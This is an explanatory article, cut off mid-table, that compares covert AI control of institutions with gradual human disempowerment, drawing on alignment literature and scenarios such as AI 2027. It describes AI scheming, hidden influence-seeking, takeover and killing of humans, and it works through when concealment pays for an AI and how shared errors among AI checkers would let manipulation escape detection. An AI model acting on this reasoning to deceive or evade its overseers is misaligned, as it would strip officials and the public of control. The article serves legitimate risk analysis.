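# Deliberate covert AI control compared with gradual disempowerment of human institutions

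## Two ways institutions could lose power and keep their form

Covert AI control and gradual disempowerment are two scenarios in research on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In both, governments, companies and armies still look much as they do today, and people still hold the offices and sign the decisions, but those people no longer determine what the institutions do. Under covert AI control, one AI system, or several acting as one, deliberately steers the institutions and keeps the humans in place as a front. Under gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence through many separate choices to hand work over to AI systems, often under pressure from competitors, and no one directs the process.

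A finance minister could still sign every budget after losing control over what is in it. In the covert version, her ministry prepares budgets with an AI system that has its own aim, such as moving as much public money as possible into computing infrastructure. The system lowers its revenue forecasts until rival programmes look unaffordable. It gives the minister several options, all of which serve its aim, and drafts the speech defending the one she picks. She signs the budget, but it would have been different if the system had had a different aim.

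In the version without a plan, the ministry buys a forecasting tool because it beats the ministry's own economists. Spending departments start to write their bids with AI, the bids grow to thousands of pages, and the ministry buys a second tool to read them. Economists retire and the ministry does not replace them. After some years, nobody at the ministry can work out a budget without the software. The minister still signs the budget, as in the planned version, but has no alternative to a draft they dislike. No person or AI is steering the budget towards a goal. Each purchase made sense at the time, and an auditor would have approved most of them.

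In both stories the minister keeps nominal authority, the formal right to decide that comes with an office, a vote or a signature. She has lost effective authority, the actual power to change what the ministry does. This has happened before, for instance to weak kings with strong chancellors, but then another human held the power the king had lost. Delegation here means letting an AI make or prepare a decision that a human made before. It does not by itself remove the minister's effective authority. If she can check a draft, reject it and get a workable one from somewhere else, she still decides, however much of the drafting a machine does. She stops deciding once rejecting a draft would change nothing or would leave the state without a budget.

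The word "alignment" has two uses here. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the second scenario its name, defines it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and applies it to economies and states as well as to AI systems. In the narrower use, an AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The budget system in the covert story is misaligned in this narrower sense. In the gradual story, each tool may do exactly what the ministry bought it for, and the ministry as a whole may still drift away from what citizens want.

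Scheming is when an AI hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them, and a takeover is when AI systems seize effective authority against the will of the humans who held it. The covert story involves both, but the story of the purchases involves neither, because officials gave the authority away in small pieces. If a few people had secretly instructed the budget system, effective authority would have passed to them, which would be power concentration rather than rule by an AI.

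### Earlier accounts of hidden rule and of drift

In a short note, *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described a ruler that the ruled might not notice. He used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom wrote that such a machine might make its presence "virtually undetectable" in people's day-to-day dealings and act only to enforce certain background conditions, such as security.

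This is only partly covert AI control, because people could know that such a machine existed without ever encountering it. Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could stop arms races that no group of rival states can stop. He worried that a bad one would be hard to correct. A badly run state loses out to its neighbours, or its people leave, or they copy what works elsewhere. None of these corrections is available under a bad singleton, and surveillance might make the arrangement permanent.

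The concept of a singleton is also too broad to separate the two versions of the finance ministry. Bostrom allowed that a singleton could form by convergence, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same values or if a self-enforcing moral code spread until everyone had reason to follow it. He called the result an "agency" in a broad sense. It would form without anyone seizing power, and perhaps without anyone planning it.

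Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds deception. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book's sixth chapter, describes a takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Third, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Secrecy in this account is a stage before open action, and institutions such as finance ministries do not survive the final phase. Under covert AI control, the third phase would continue indefinitely, so anyone who proposes it needs to explain why an AI strong enough to do without ministers would keep working through them.

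The summary also records an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The objection seems fair for an AI that has to build its power from nothing, but it is weaker for one that already drafts a ministry's budgets, because that AI can use the ministry's power.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that AI failure would look like a single malicious system catching its makers off guard. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes failure in two parts, the first of which resembles the ministry that drifts. Machine learning is good at finding, by trial and error, ways to improve results that can be measured soon, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. So it will do more to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and more to increase a person's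 wealth on paper than her control over resources. Institutions will replace what they care about with measurable proxies, and these will diverge from the real goals as optimisation gets stronger. In one of Christiano's examples, investors own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so.

People would notice some of this and repair it for a while by choosing better measures or forbidding particular abuses. Eventually the repairs would become too complicated for human reasoning and would themselves require trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer and a country that slowed down would fall behind.

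In the second part, some of the systems seek influence for their own ends. Training searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well too, because systems that perform well are trusted with more. Tests for good behaviour do not easily remove such a system, because they reward whatever looks good to the tester. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. One reason to expect it often is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. However, training changes systems gradually, and might get them to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending.

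In *What failure looks like*, the influence-seekers stay useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Then, probably during a war or a disaster, they stop cooperating, causing obvious destruction. The scenario also has a quieter ending, in which leaders discover that despite their "nominal authority" they do not control the army or the bureaucracy. Nobody carries out their orders, and their attempts to respond fail for the same reason. Christiano added that such "bloodless revolutions" could proceed by legal means or by manipulation.

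That passage is perhaps the closest precursor to the idea of covert AI control. The important difference is that it describes many influence-seekers with no single plan. Each intends something, but none of them necessarily intends the outcome. Christiano also saw no clear line between a system whose measurable stand-in has broken down and one that was never pursuing the stand-in. Real cases may well fall between the two.

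In the comments under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman said he thought its mild wording led readers to miss that AI systems would end up holding military force. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. Shulman also expected the intermediate conditions to be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right, an institution that has kept its form but lost its power, like the finance ministry, is in a temporary stage, whichever way it got there.

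### Pace and intention

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separated a decisive from an accumulative hypothesis about how AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. This is the contrast that later writers most often build on. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe through abrupt, large-scale events. The reasoning comes largely from Bostrom, who argued that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal, and that most final goals give it reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might therefore remove the humans who could stop it, without any malice towards them. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot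 recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out in the blackout among people who have stopped trusting what they see and read. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

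Her two hypotheses differ in where the disturbance starts (one superintelligence or many systems), how it spreads, and whether it accelerates at once or builds up. This contrast is not the same as the one between covert control and gradual disempowerment, though pace, the most visible difference, makes the two easy to confuse. An AI can pursue a plan slowly. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes a system that prefers restraint and secrecy because it does not age and can plan over much longer periods than people usually consider. Drift can also be quick. In the same comment thread, Christiano conceded that the period in which humans lose control of society through bad measures might look brief to an onlooker, with an open takeover following perhaps about a year after things went wrong.

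The accumulative story also involves deliberate action throughout. Criminals break into household devices, propagandists target voters, and somebody orchestrates the attack on the grids. None of these people intends the final result, the collapse of civilisation, but their actions are far from sensible purchases. Kasirzadeh's path ends in the breakdown of institutions, whereas the finance ministry keeps publishing budgets in both versions, and those budgets may be very good by the usual indicators.

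Covert AI control differs from gradual disempowerment in that some agent's goals explain what the institutions do, so different goals would have led to a different outcome. The number of AI systems involved does not reliably show whether there is such an intention, because a thousand copies of one model could act on a common plan, and a single model used in every ministry could have no plan at all.

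Kulveit and colleagues came closest to putting the contrast in these terms in January 2025, when they described a loss of human influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". But they were arguing against scenarios that are both sudden and coordinated, so pace and intention change together in their paper. Their account of the state includes a case much like the finance ministry. Politicians ostensibly make the decisions, but look to AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is. By 2026 the idea had reached a general audience. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, the robotics analyst Jay Chooi contrasted it with the familiar fear of rogue AI and said AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do".

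Much of the literature still classifies scenarios by speed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) groups the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues as gradual and contrasts them with sudden takeover. He objects that both describe only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the political conflict that the spread of AI would provoke. This is a serious objection to drift, which requires people to keep delegating for years without organised refusal. A patient AI deliberately steering institutions would face the same conflict, but it could respond by calming it, dividing the opponents or waiting. Classifying by speed alone would group the two cases together despite this difference.

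The difference between the two scenarios matters in practice to people who work in the finance ministry. They would want to know what evidence could distinguish the two, such as whether the errors in the forecasts all favour one outcome or vary with the tool that made them. They would also want to know which safeguards work against each scenario. Finding and removing a scheming system could restore the minister's power under covert control, but in gradual disempowerment there is no such system to find. With limited money and attention to divide between the two dangers, they would also have to ask how probable each one is.

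## How one AI could rule from behind human institutions

Under covert AI control, an AI's goals explain what institutions do, but this is hidden from officials and the public, who believe that humans still decide. An AI that governs openly does not meet this definition. Neither does a biased forecasting tool, however much it changes the budget, unless the system produces the bias in order to change the budget.

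The argument that this could happen has five premises, and all of them must hold for the same AI at the same time:

1. The AI makes plans and carries them out coherently over years.
2. It has goals that power would serve.
3. It expects hidden control to serve those goals better than obedience or an open seizure of power.
4. It can influence enough institutions at once.
5. It stays undetected.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", his term for seeking power in ways nobody intended. He sorts them into conditions on the AI's agency, motivation and incentives, which correspond to the first three premises. These conditions cover every kind of bid for power, including a clumsy hack or an open coup, but covert control requires more at each step.

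### Planning over years

An AI that goes rogue in Carlsmith's sense must be able to search for, compare and execute plans. The behaviour in question must also come from that planning, since a language model that can plan may still produce a particular answer without doing so. The AI must stick to its plan and know enough about the world to consider seizing power as an option. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet these conditions by default, because companies want assistants that can run a business or finish a week-long coding project, which takes nearly all of the same abilities.

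Sticking to the plan is the hardest of these for a hidden ruler. The AI in the finance ministry would have to shade its forecasts in the same direction in March and in October, over thousands of separate pieces of work, and keep track of what it had told whom. Experiments by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give some reason to doubt that it could. They divided the errors of AI models into bias, which is what a model gets wrong in the same way every time, and variance, which is the scatter between repeated attempts at one task. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

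incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model's incoherence score is 0 if it always makes the same mistake, as a system with a stable wrong goal would, and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern. Hägele and colleagues gave Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more consistent, and often less, although that trend was noisy. They concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

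These results do not rule out long plans. The measure describes how errors divide between types, not how many there are, so a model can score worse on it while getting better at long tasks. The tasks also had clear right answers, and nobody had given the models a hidden goal to maintain. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify a training goal badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

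They also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. They consider this impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent can rarely go back and try again. Drafting is an exception, because an AI that writes budget papers can produce a hundred versions and submit the one that fits its plan. An AI that rules through paperwork can therefore correct much of its own random error before anyone sees it.

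### Goals that power would serve

Power is useful to an AI only if it cares about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain the power and then use it. In Carlsmith's example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but may not have time to hack into them. He finds this condition harder to judge than the ones on planning, because many of the tasks people want done are short and he sees no strong commercial case for AI that optimises over unlimited time. Covert control makes the condition stricter, because influence through advice builds up slowly. The budget system might need several cycles to move much money.

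An AI could have long-term goals because its job runs for years, such as helping a company grow or managing a pension. It could also acquire them by accident. An AI trained to be harmless might take that to include avoiding harm in the distant future, and Carlsmith notes that its designers need not have intended or expected this. Long-term goals of either kind would give an AI some use for power, but whether it would deceive a government to gain power depends on its other options.

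### Hiding, obeying and open seizure

Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best option within the rules. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI is with the permitted option, how much it values the power it could gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (inhibition), and how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion). He illustrates this with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has to weigh her job and salary against a fortune she could spend only on the run, her reluctance to lie and steal, and the prospect of getting caught. If p is the chance of success, going rogue is rational when

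p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether even a superintelligent AI would meet this condition. The traditional argument says it would, but assumes the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would run little risk of failure and could choose a method its inhibitions allow, so even a mild preference for power would be enough to motivate it. This argument gives little support to the covert control scenario, because an AI that could take over openly with near certainty has little reason to rule through human officials. A much weaker AI would probably fail and would do better to obey, so hiding is the best choice only for an AI with capabilities somewhere in between.

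Invented numbers can illustrate how wide that range might be. Suppose an AI with no inhibitions values obedient service at 40, hidden control at 70, open rule at 100 and failure at 0. If hidden control succeeds nine times in ten, trying it is worth 63 on average, and open seizure is better only if its own chance of success is above 63 per cent. If hidden control succeeds only half the time, trying it is worth 35, which is less than obedience. The AI would therefore choose hidden control only if it was likely to succeed at concealment and doubted that it could take power by force.

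An AI could well be in that position while people can still switch it off and while it depends on them for electricity, chips and soldiers. Existing institutions also have tax revenue, legal powers and a public that mostly obeys them, which an AI that seized power openly would have to replace or fight for.

Ruling from behind human institutions is less useful to an AI than ruling openly, because the people in front can still refuse. A minister may reject all the AI's options on a hunch, or lose an election to someone who distrusts the software. Ruling this way is also slower, since a programme of data centres has to go through committees, a parliament and perhaps the courts. The AI also has to give the finance ministry, the central bank and the auditors consistent accounts of revenue, or explain the differences. Among 50 institutions, there are 1,225 pairs that could compare what it told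 them, and each additional institution is another place where somebody might discover the AI's control.

AI 2027, a fictional forecast of AI development, includes such a choice in its "race" ending. An American company, OpenBrain, keeps using a model called Agent-4 after researchers report signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials in the US government. It could plausibly stage a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it works through the political system, adjusting its advice and trading favours. In 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. A year later, leaders and managers still hold their positions, but their authority is a charade.

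In the story, the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in the way of its factories. By then, AI has ruled from behind human institutions for about two and a half years. The story gives a good reason to start ruling this way but no reason to continue once robots can do the institutions' work. Covert control could last only if the AI still needed people or had goals that human institutions did not obstruct.

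### Reaching enough institutions

Advice is the most direct channel, because when an official asks what to do, the AI can recommend whatever serves its aim. Drafting lets it influence even people who never ask for advice, since whoever writes the first version of a long bill makes hundreds of small choices that later readers leave alone. The AI can also control the agenda by selecting which options reach the people who decide. A minister may choose freely among four budgets and have no say over the thirty that never reached her desk. An AI that summarises reports, sorts correspondence and produces forecasts also controls much of what officials know. It can persuade officials too, and its persuasion need not be superhuman. The AI 2027 scenario is meant to work even if its AI, Agent-5, is only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

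An official can resist any one of these channels. A minister who distrusts the advice can check it against the data, but the check is worthless if the same system supplies the data. The problem is worse when AI systems in different organisations share a goal. A ministry could ask the central bank for a second opinion and the auditors for a third, and get the same view each time. The systems might not even need to communicate, because copies of one model with the same goal and similar information could arrive at the same plan separately.

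Influence slight enough to escape notice may be too slight to matter. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story in which the AI serves a human. The reader doubted that slightly sabotaging the CEO's opponents and slightly biasing the media would do much to change who ended up in charge. After others pointed out that Agent-5, the story's AI, is far better than any human at politics, the reader found the story more plausible but kept the objection for weaker systems. The objection is strongest for contests that everyone watches, such as a national election. But many budget and contract decisions are close and attract little attention, and a small push in the same direction each year could add up to a great deal of money.

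Competition between AI companies looks like the more serious obstacle. AI 2027 has a single dominant American developer, OpenBrain. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. If the ministry, the central bank and the auditors buy from different companies, no single AI works in all three, and a rival system might expose the manipulation. But the rival AIs could also make a deal. In the race ending of AI 2027, the leading Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing and agrees to cooperate with it against the humans. AIs bound by such a deal could count as a single actor, but they would have to reach it in secret and keep it despite having different goals.

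### Staying hidden

Suppose an AI steers 50 institutions, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. The AI gets through the year only if all 50 miss it, which has a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The yearly chance of exposure is therefore

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent

Its chance of staying hidden for ten years is 0.98^500, about one in 24,000. At those odds, the AI in the earlier example would do better to obey.

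Research on human conspiracies uses the same expression. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the rate at which a plot with N members fails, where p is each member's small chance of revealing it. The related study *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimated that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would fail within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands in under five years. Those leaks come from people who know the secret, but officials under covert AI control do not know it, so they cannot reveal it deliberately or by accident. Exposure depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, and the 2 per cent in the example is an invented figure for how often that happens.

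The assumption of independence matters even more than the 2 per cent figure. Institutions that use the same AI system to check their other AI may all miss the scheme. The next table keeps the 2 per cent but applies it to each checking system, assuming that the institutions sharing a system either all detect the scheme or all miss it.

| Separate checking systems among 50 institutions | Chance of exposure in a year | Chance of staying hidden for ten years |
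|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 6% | 55% |
| 1 | 2% | 82% |

A blind spot that lasts from year to year helps the AI more. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no institution can recognise this kind of manipulation, and a 10 per cent chance that they all can, in which case each has a 20 per cent chance per year of spotting it. Each institution's average chance of detecting it is still 2 per cent per year. The chance of exposure is about 10 per cent in the first year and hardly rises afterwards, because if institutions could recognise the scheme, at least one would almost certainly have exposed it by then. The AI therefore has a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden permanently.

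Different AI models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. An auditor's AI could likewise pass a bad revenue forecast if it would have made the same mistake.

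Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from the method, which subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. For example, two models that answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that excess agreement depends on the baseline one assumes for independence, and on which models and questions one compares.

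People may still provide an independent check. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT was released, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Those forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and not every official who reads an AI's summary is.

These studies all measured honest mistakes, and none tested whether one AI would miss another's deliberate manipulation. A scheming AI that knew which mistakes its checkers shared could hide its manipulation among them, so the overlap might be greater in practice than in the tests. The evidence is good enough to reject the 64 per cent figure for institutions that check AI with AI, but not to replace it with another number.

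The calculation also assumes that exposure ends the scheme. In AI 2027, researchers gather evidence against Agent-4 and their memo reaches the *New York Times*, but the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the model because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If institutions acted on only one discovery in four, each institution's effective chance of stopping the AI in a given year would fall from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The combined chance for 50 independent institutions would fall from 64 to 22 per cent.

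## How institutions could lose power without anyone taking it

Gradual disempowerment happens in the open, so an auditor would have no secret to expose. Every contract and budget could be public, and newspapers could report that another agency had automated its casework. The argument for this scenario doesn't assume deception or long-term planning, but it needs an explanation for why people would keep giving up power when they can see it happening and nobody is forcing them.

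Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pay attention. AI that does these things better and more cheaply removes that dependence. Organisations that keep humans in place anyway then lose out to competitors. On this account, people who lose influence in the economy also become less able to defend themselves in politics and culture, and losses there weaken them further in the economy, until they cannot recover what they have lost.

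### Why it matters that institutions need people

Some human influence over institutions is explicit. Citizens vote, customers choose what to buy, and shareholders dismiss directors. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence, because institutions stop working when enough people stop cooperating. An employer that mistreats its workers risks a strike. A government that ruins its citizens collects less tax, and if it orders its army to fire on a crowd, the soldiers may refuse.

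A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes this starting point. It questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and how that could be measured. If institutions began putting output ahead of people long ago, a model that starts from well-behaved institutions may get both the causes and the remedies wrong. However, the gradual disempowerment argument requires only that institutions would have treated people worse if they had needed them less, whether or not they aim at human flourishing.

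History gives mixed support even to this weaker claim. Plantation owners needed slaves and treated them brutally. After the Black Death, scarce labourers in England won higher wages, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries. So being needed gives people influence only if they can also refuse, leave or organise. Retired people are a different kind of counterexample. They do little paid work but still receive large pensions in rich democracies, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in states that depend on everyone else's work. Much of the argument depends on whether voting would still give people influence in a state that needs hardly any of its citizens, which no society has yet tested.

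### The economy

Most people live on wages, and their spending guides what companies produce. Earlier machines took over some work but left other work for people to move into. Kulveit and colleagues call AI a "unique disruptor" because it could compete with people in nearly all work, including whatever new jobs appear. Income would then go to the owners of AI systems instead of workers. Companies would have reason to make fewer goods for workers and more of what other companies want, such as chips and power stations.

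One objection comes from the theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its lead will be larger in some tasks than in others, so people can still find work where its lead is smallest. But the theory does not predict how much that work will pay. If an AI can do an hour of a clerk's work for 20 cents, no employer has a reason to pay the clerk more than 20 cents for it. People who own shares or land could still do well, and governments could tax the gains and share them out, so falling wages would disempower most people only if governments failed to do this.

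A company director who sees the danger can do little about it alone. Suppose people manage half of an industry and AI manages the other half. The human-managed half grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI-managed half by 20 per cent. After 20 years the human-managed firms have all survived and grown to more than two and a half times their original size, but their share of the industry has fallen from 50 to about 6 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people can grow richer while their share of influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

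These growth rates are invented, and the gap between them matters most. If directors who take advice from AI but still decide for themselves do as well as those who hand over the decisions, they will not lose ground to competitors. A gap might open because human approval takes time. A firm whose software can reprice its products every minute gains little from that speed if a manager has to approve each change. Firms can also expand an AI workforce by buying more computing power, whereas a new human manager needs years of training. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make those skills scarce before AI could fully replace them.

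### The state

A state needs revenue, officials, and people willing to enforce its orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that AI has freed from these needs to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or other natural resources. A rentier state can keep taxes low, so it has less reason to bargain with its citizens over spending. It can also use the income to buy support and pay the police. A government that got most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies would be in much the same position and have more to fear from those companies leaving than from its voters going on strike.

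Political scientists disagree about how much resource income harms democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government, after allowing for other differences between countries. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for rising resource income to make them less democratic. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Existing democracies might likewise survive large revenues from AI.

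The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because an oil state still employs human police, soldiers and clerks. Many uprisings have succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would not face that refusal, and it could use software to replace officials who resigned in protest. Norway's experience suggests that a democracy can do without most of its citizens' taxes, but it is not evidence about a state that can also do without their labour and obedience.

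The state that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not be cruel, and it may be very competent. Its laws could become too long and too closely linked for legislators to follow, while its agencies might answer citizens faster than human officials did. States also face pressure from their rivals, as firms do. If a neighbouring country's software revises its defence plans every day, a parliament that takes six weeks to debate its own looks like a weakness, and a government could shorten the debate without meaning to harm democracy.

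### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People copy stories, habits and beliefs from one another, and the ones they copy most become common. Harmful beliefs can spread this way too, but a belief that ruins its followers usually loses the people who would pass it on. AI weakens this limit once it writes much of what people read, chooses what they see, and talks to them for hours a day. A belief could then spread because it keeps people using a product, or because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it harms the people who hold it.

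Attachment to AI could make people less inclined to object when institutions rely on it. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Companies will probably design the personalities of AI companions for profit. The experiment does not show that children adopt a robot's opinions or keep the bond into adulthood. Still, people who have asked an AI for advice since childhood might see nothing wrong with a government that does the same.

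Culture is the hardest of the three systems to assess. Workers can tell when their wages fall, but people whose opinions have changed usually feel that they have learned something, and they may be right. Without some account of which changes of mind people would endorse on reflection, it is hard to distinguish a loss of influence over culture from ordinary cultural change.

### From separate losses to a permanent one

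People normally use one institution to correct another. For example, workers who lose their jobs to machines can vote for a government that taxes the machines, and journalists can expose a minister who signs documents without reading them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken several of these remedies at once. As companies replaced workers, trade unions would lose members and money, while the companies would have more to spend on lobbying. The government would depend on those companies for revenue, so it would hesitate to regulate them. Newspapers that might criticize this would have replaced their reporters with AI too.

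Losses that reinforce one another do not necessarily lead to total loss. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one system costs them a further *k* points elsewhere, and that those points cause losses in turn. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), as long as k is less than 1

Suppose each point of influence that people lose causes them to lose a further k points. At k = 0.5, an initial loss of one point grows to a total of two. At k = 0.9, it grows to ten. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that k is above zero, but nobody has measured it, and the catastrophe they fear requires it to be close to 1 or higher.

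Even a very large loss of influence need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they keep or regain it. Under its definition, neither temporary delegation nor dependence on AI counts as permanent disempowerment. People can have meaningful influence without supervising everything, as long as they can shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI works. If the finance ministry's software failed next year, its retired economists could come back and put together a rough budget, but if it failed after 40 years, no one with their experience would be left to do it.

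In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux identifies three obstacles to taking power back: the loss of skills, the cost of removing AI from all the organisations that have built it into their work, and the need for AI systems in control to decide to return power to humans. The first two make recovery slow and expensive, but people have rebuilt lost industries and ruined states before. Whether the loss of power is permanent depends mostly on the third, because humans would no longer be the ones deciding whether to recover.

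### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told an earlier story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's cash flow, work and internal messages. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that automate heavily outperform the rest, and those that no longer have to wait for humans do best when they trade with one another. They become what Critch calls the production web, a network of automated companies that mine, build and manufacture largely for each other.

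Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to bring a legal case against the companies. Even their human board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

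Critch told several versions of the story, in which different jobs are automated first but the outcome is the same. He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out. If one company in the web had refused to automate, a competitor would have taken its customers. In the covert story, by contrast, the budget depended on one system's aim.

Governments have little part in the Production Web, which makes it less convincing than the later argument by Kulveit and colleagues. A state with an army and a tax office could act against companies that were draining its rivers, at least in the early years. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why it might not, by describing how the state comes to depend on those companies. Their account also allows for outcomes short of extinction, in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. People disagree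 about whether either story could still happen if every AI faithfully served its user.

### Counting who can decide

These accounts describe a direction of change but give no way to measure how far an institution has moved. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a measure based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. A central concept in that theory is the decisive coalition. A coalition is usually defined as decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the whole group chooses *x* over *y* whenever every member of the coalition prefers *x*, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

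Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are humans and how many are AI systems. They describe three ways humans can lose power. Organisations can remove humans from decisions, organisations can give AI systems a share in making them, or AI systems can gain agenda control, as the budget system in the covert story does when it chooses the minister's options.

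A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates the measures. Any three members can decide a question and no two can, so the minimal coalitions are the 10 possible groups of three. If all five members are human, all 10 coalitions are entirely human. The next table shows what happens as AI systems replace members one at a time.

| AI members of the committee | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
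|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
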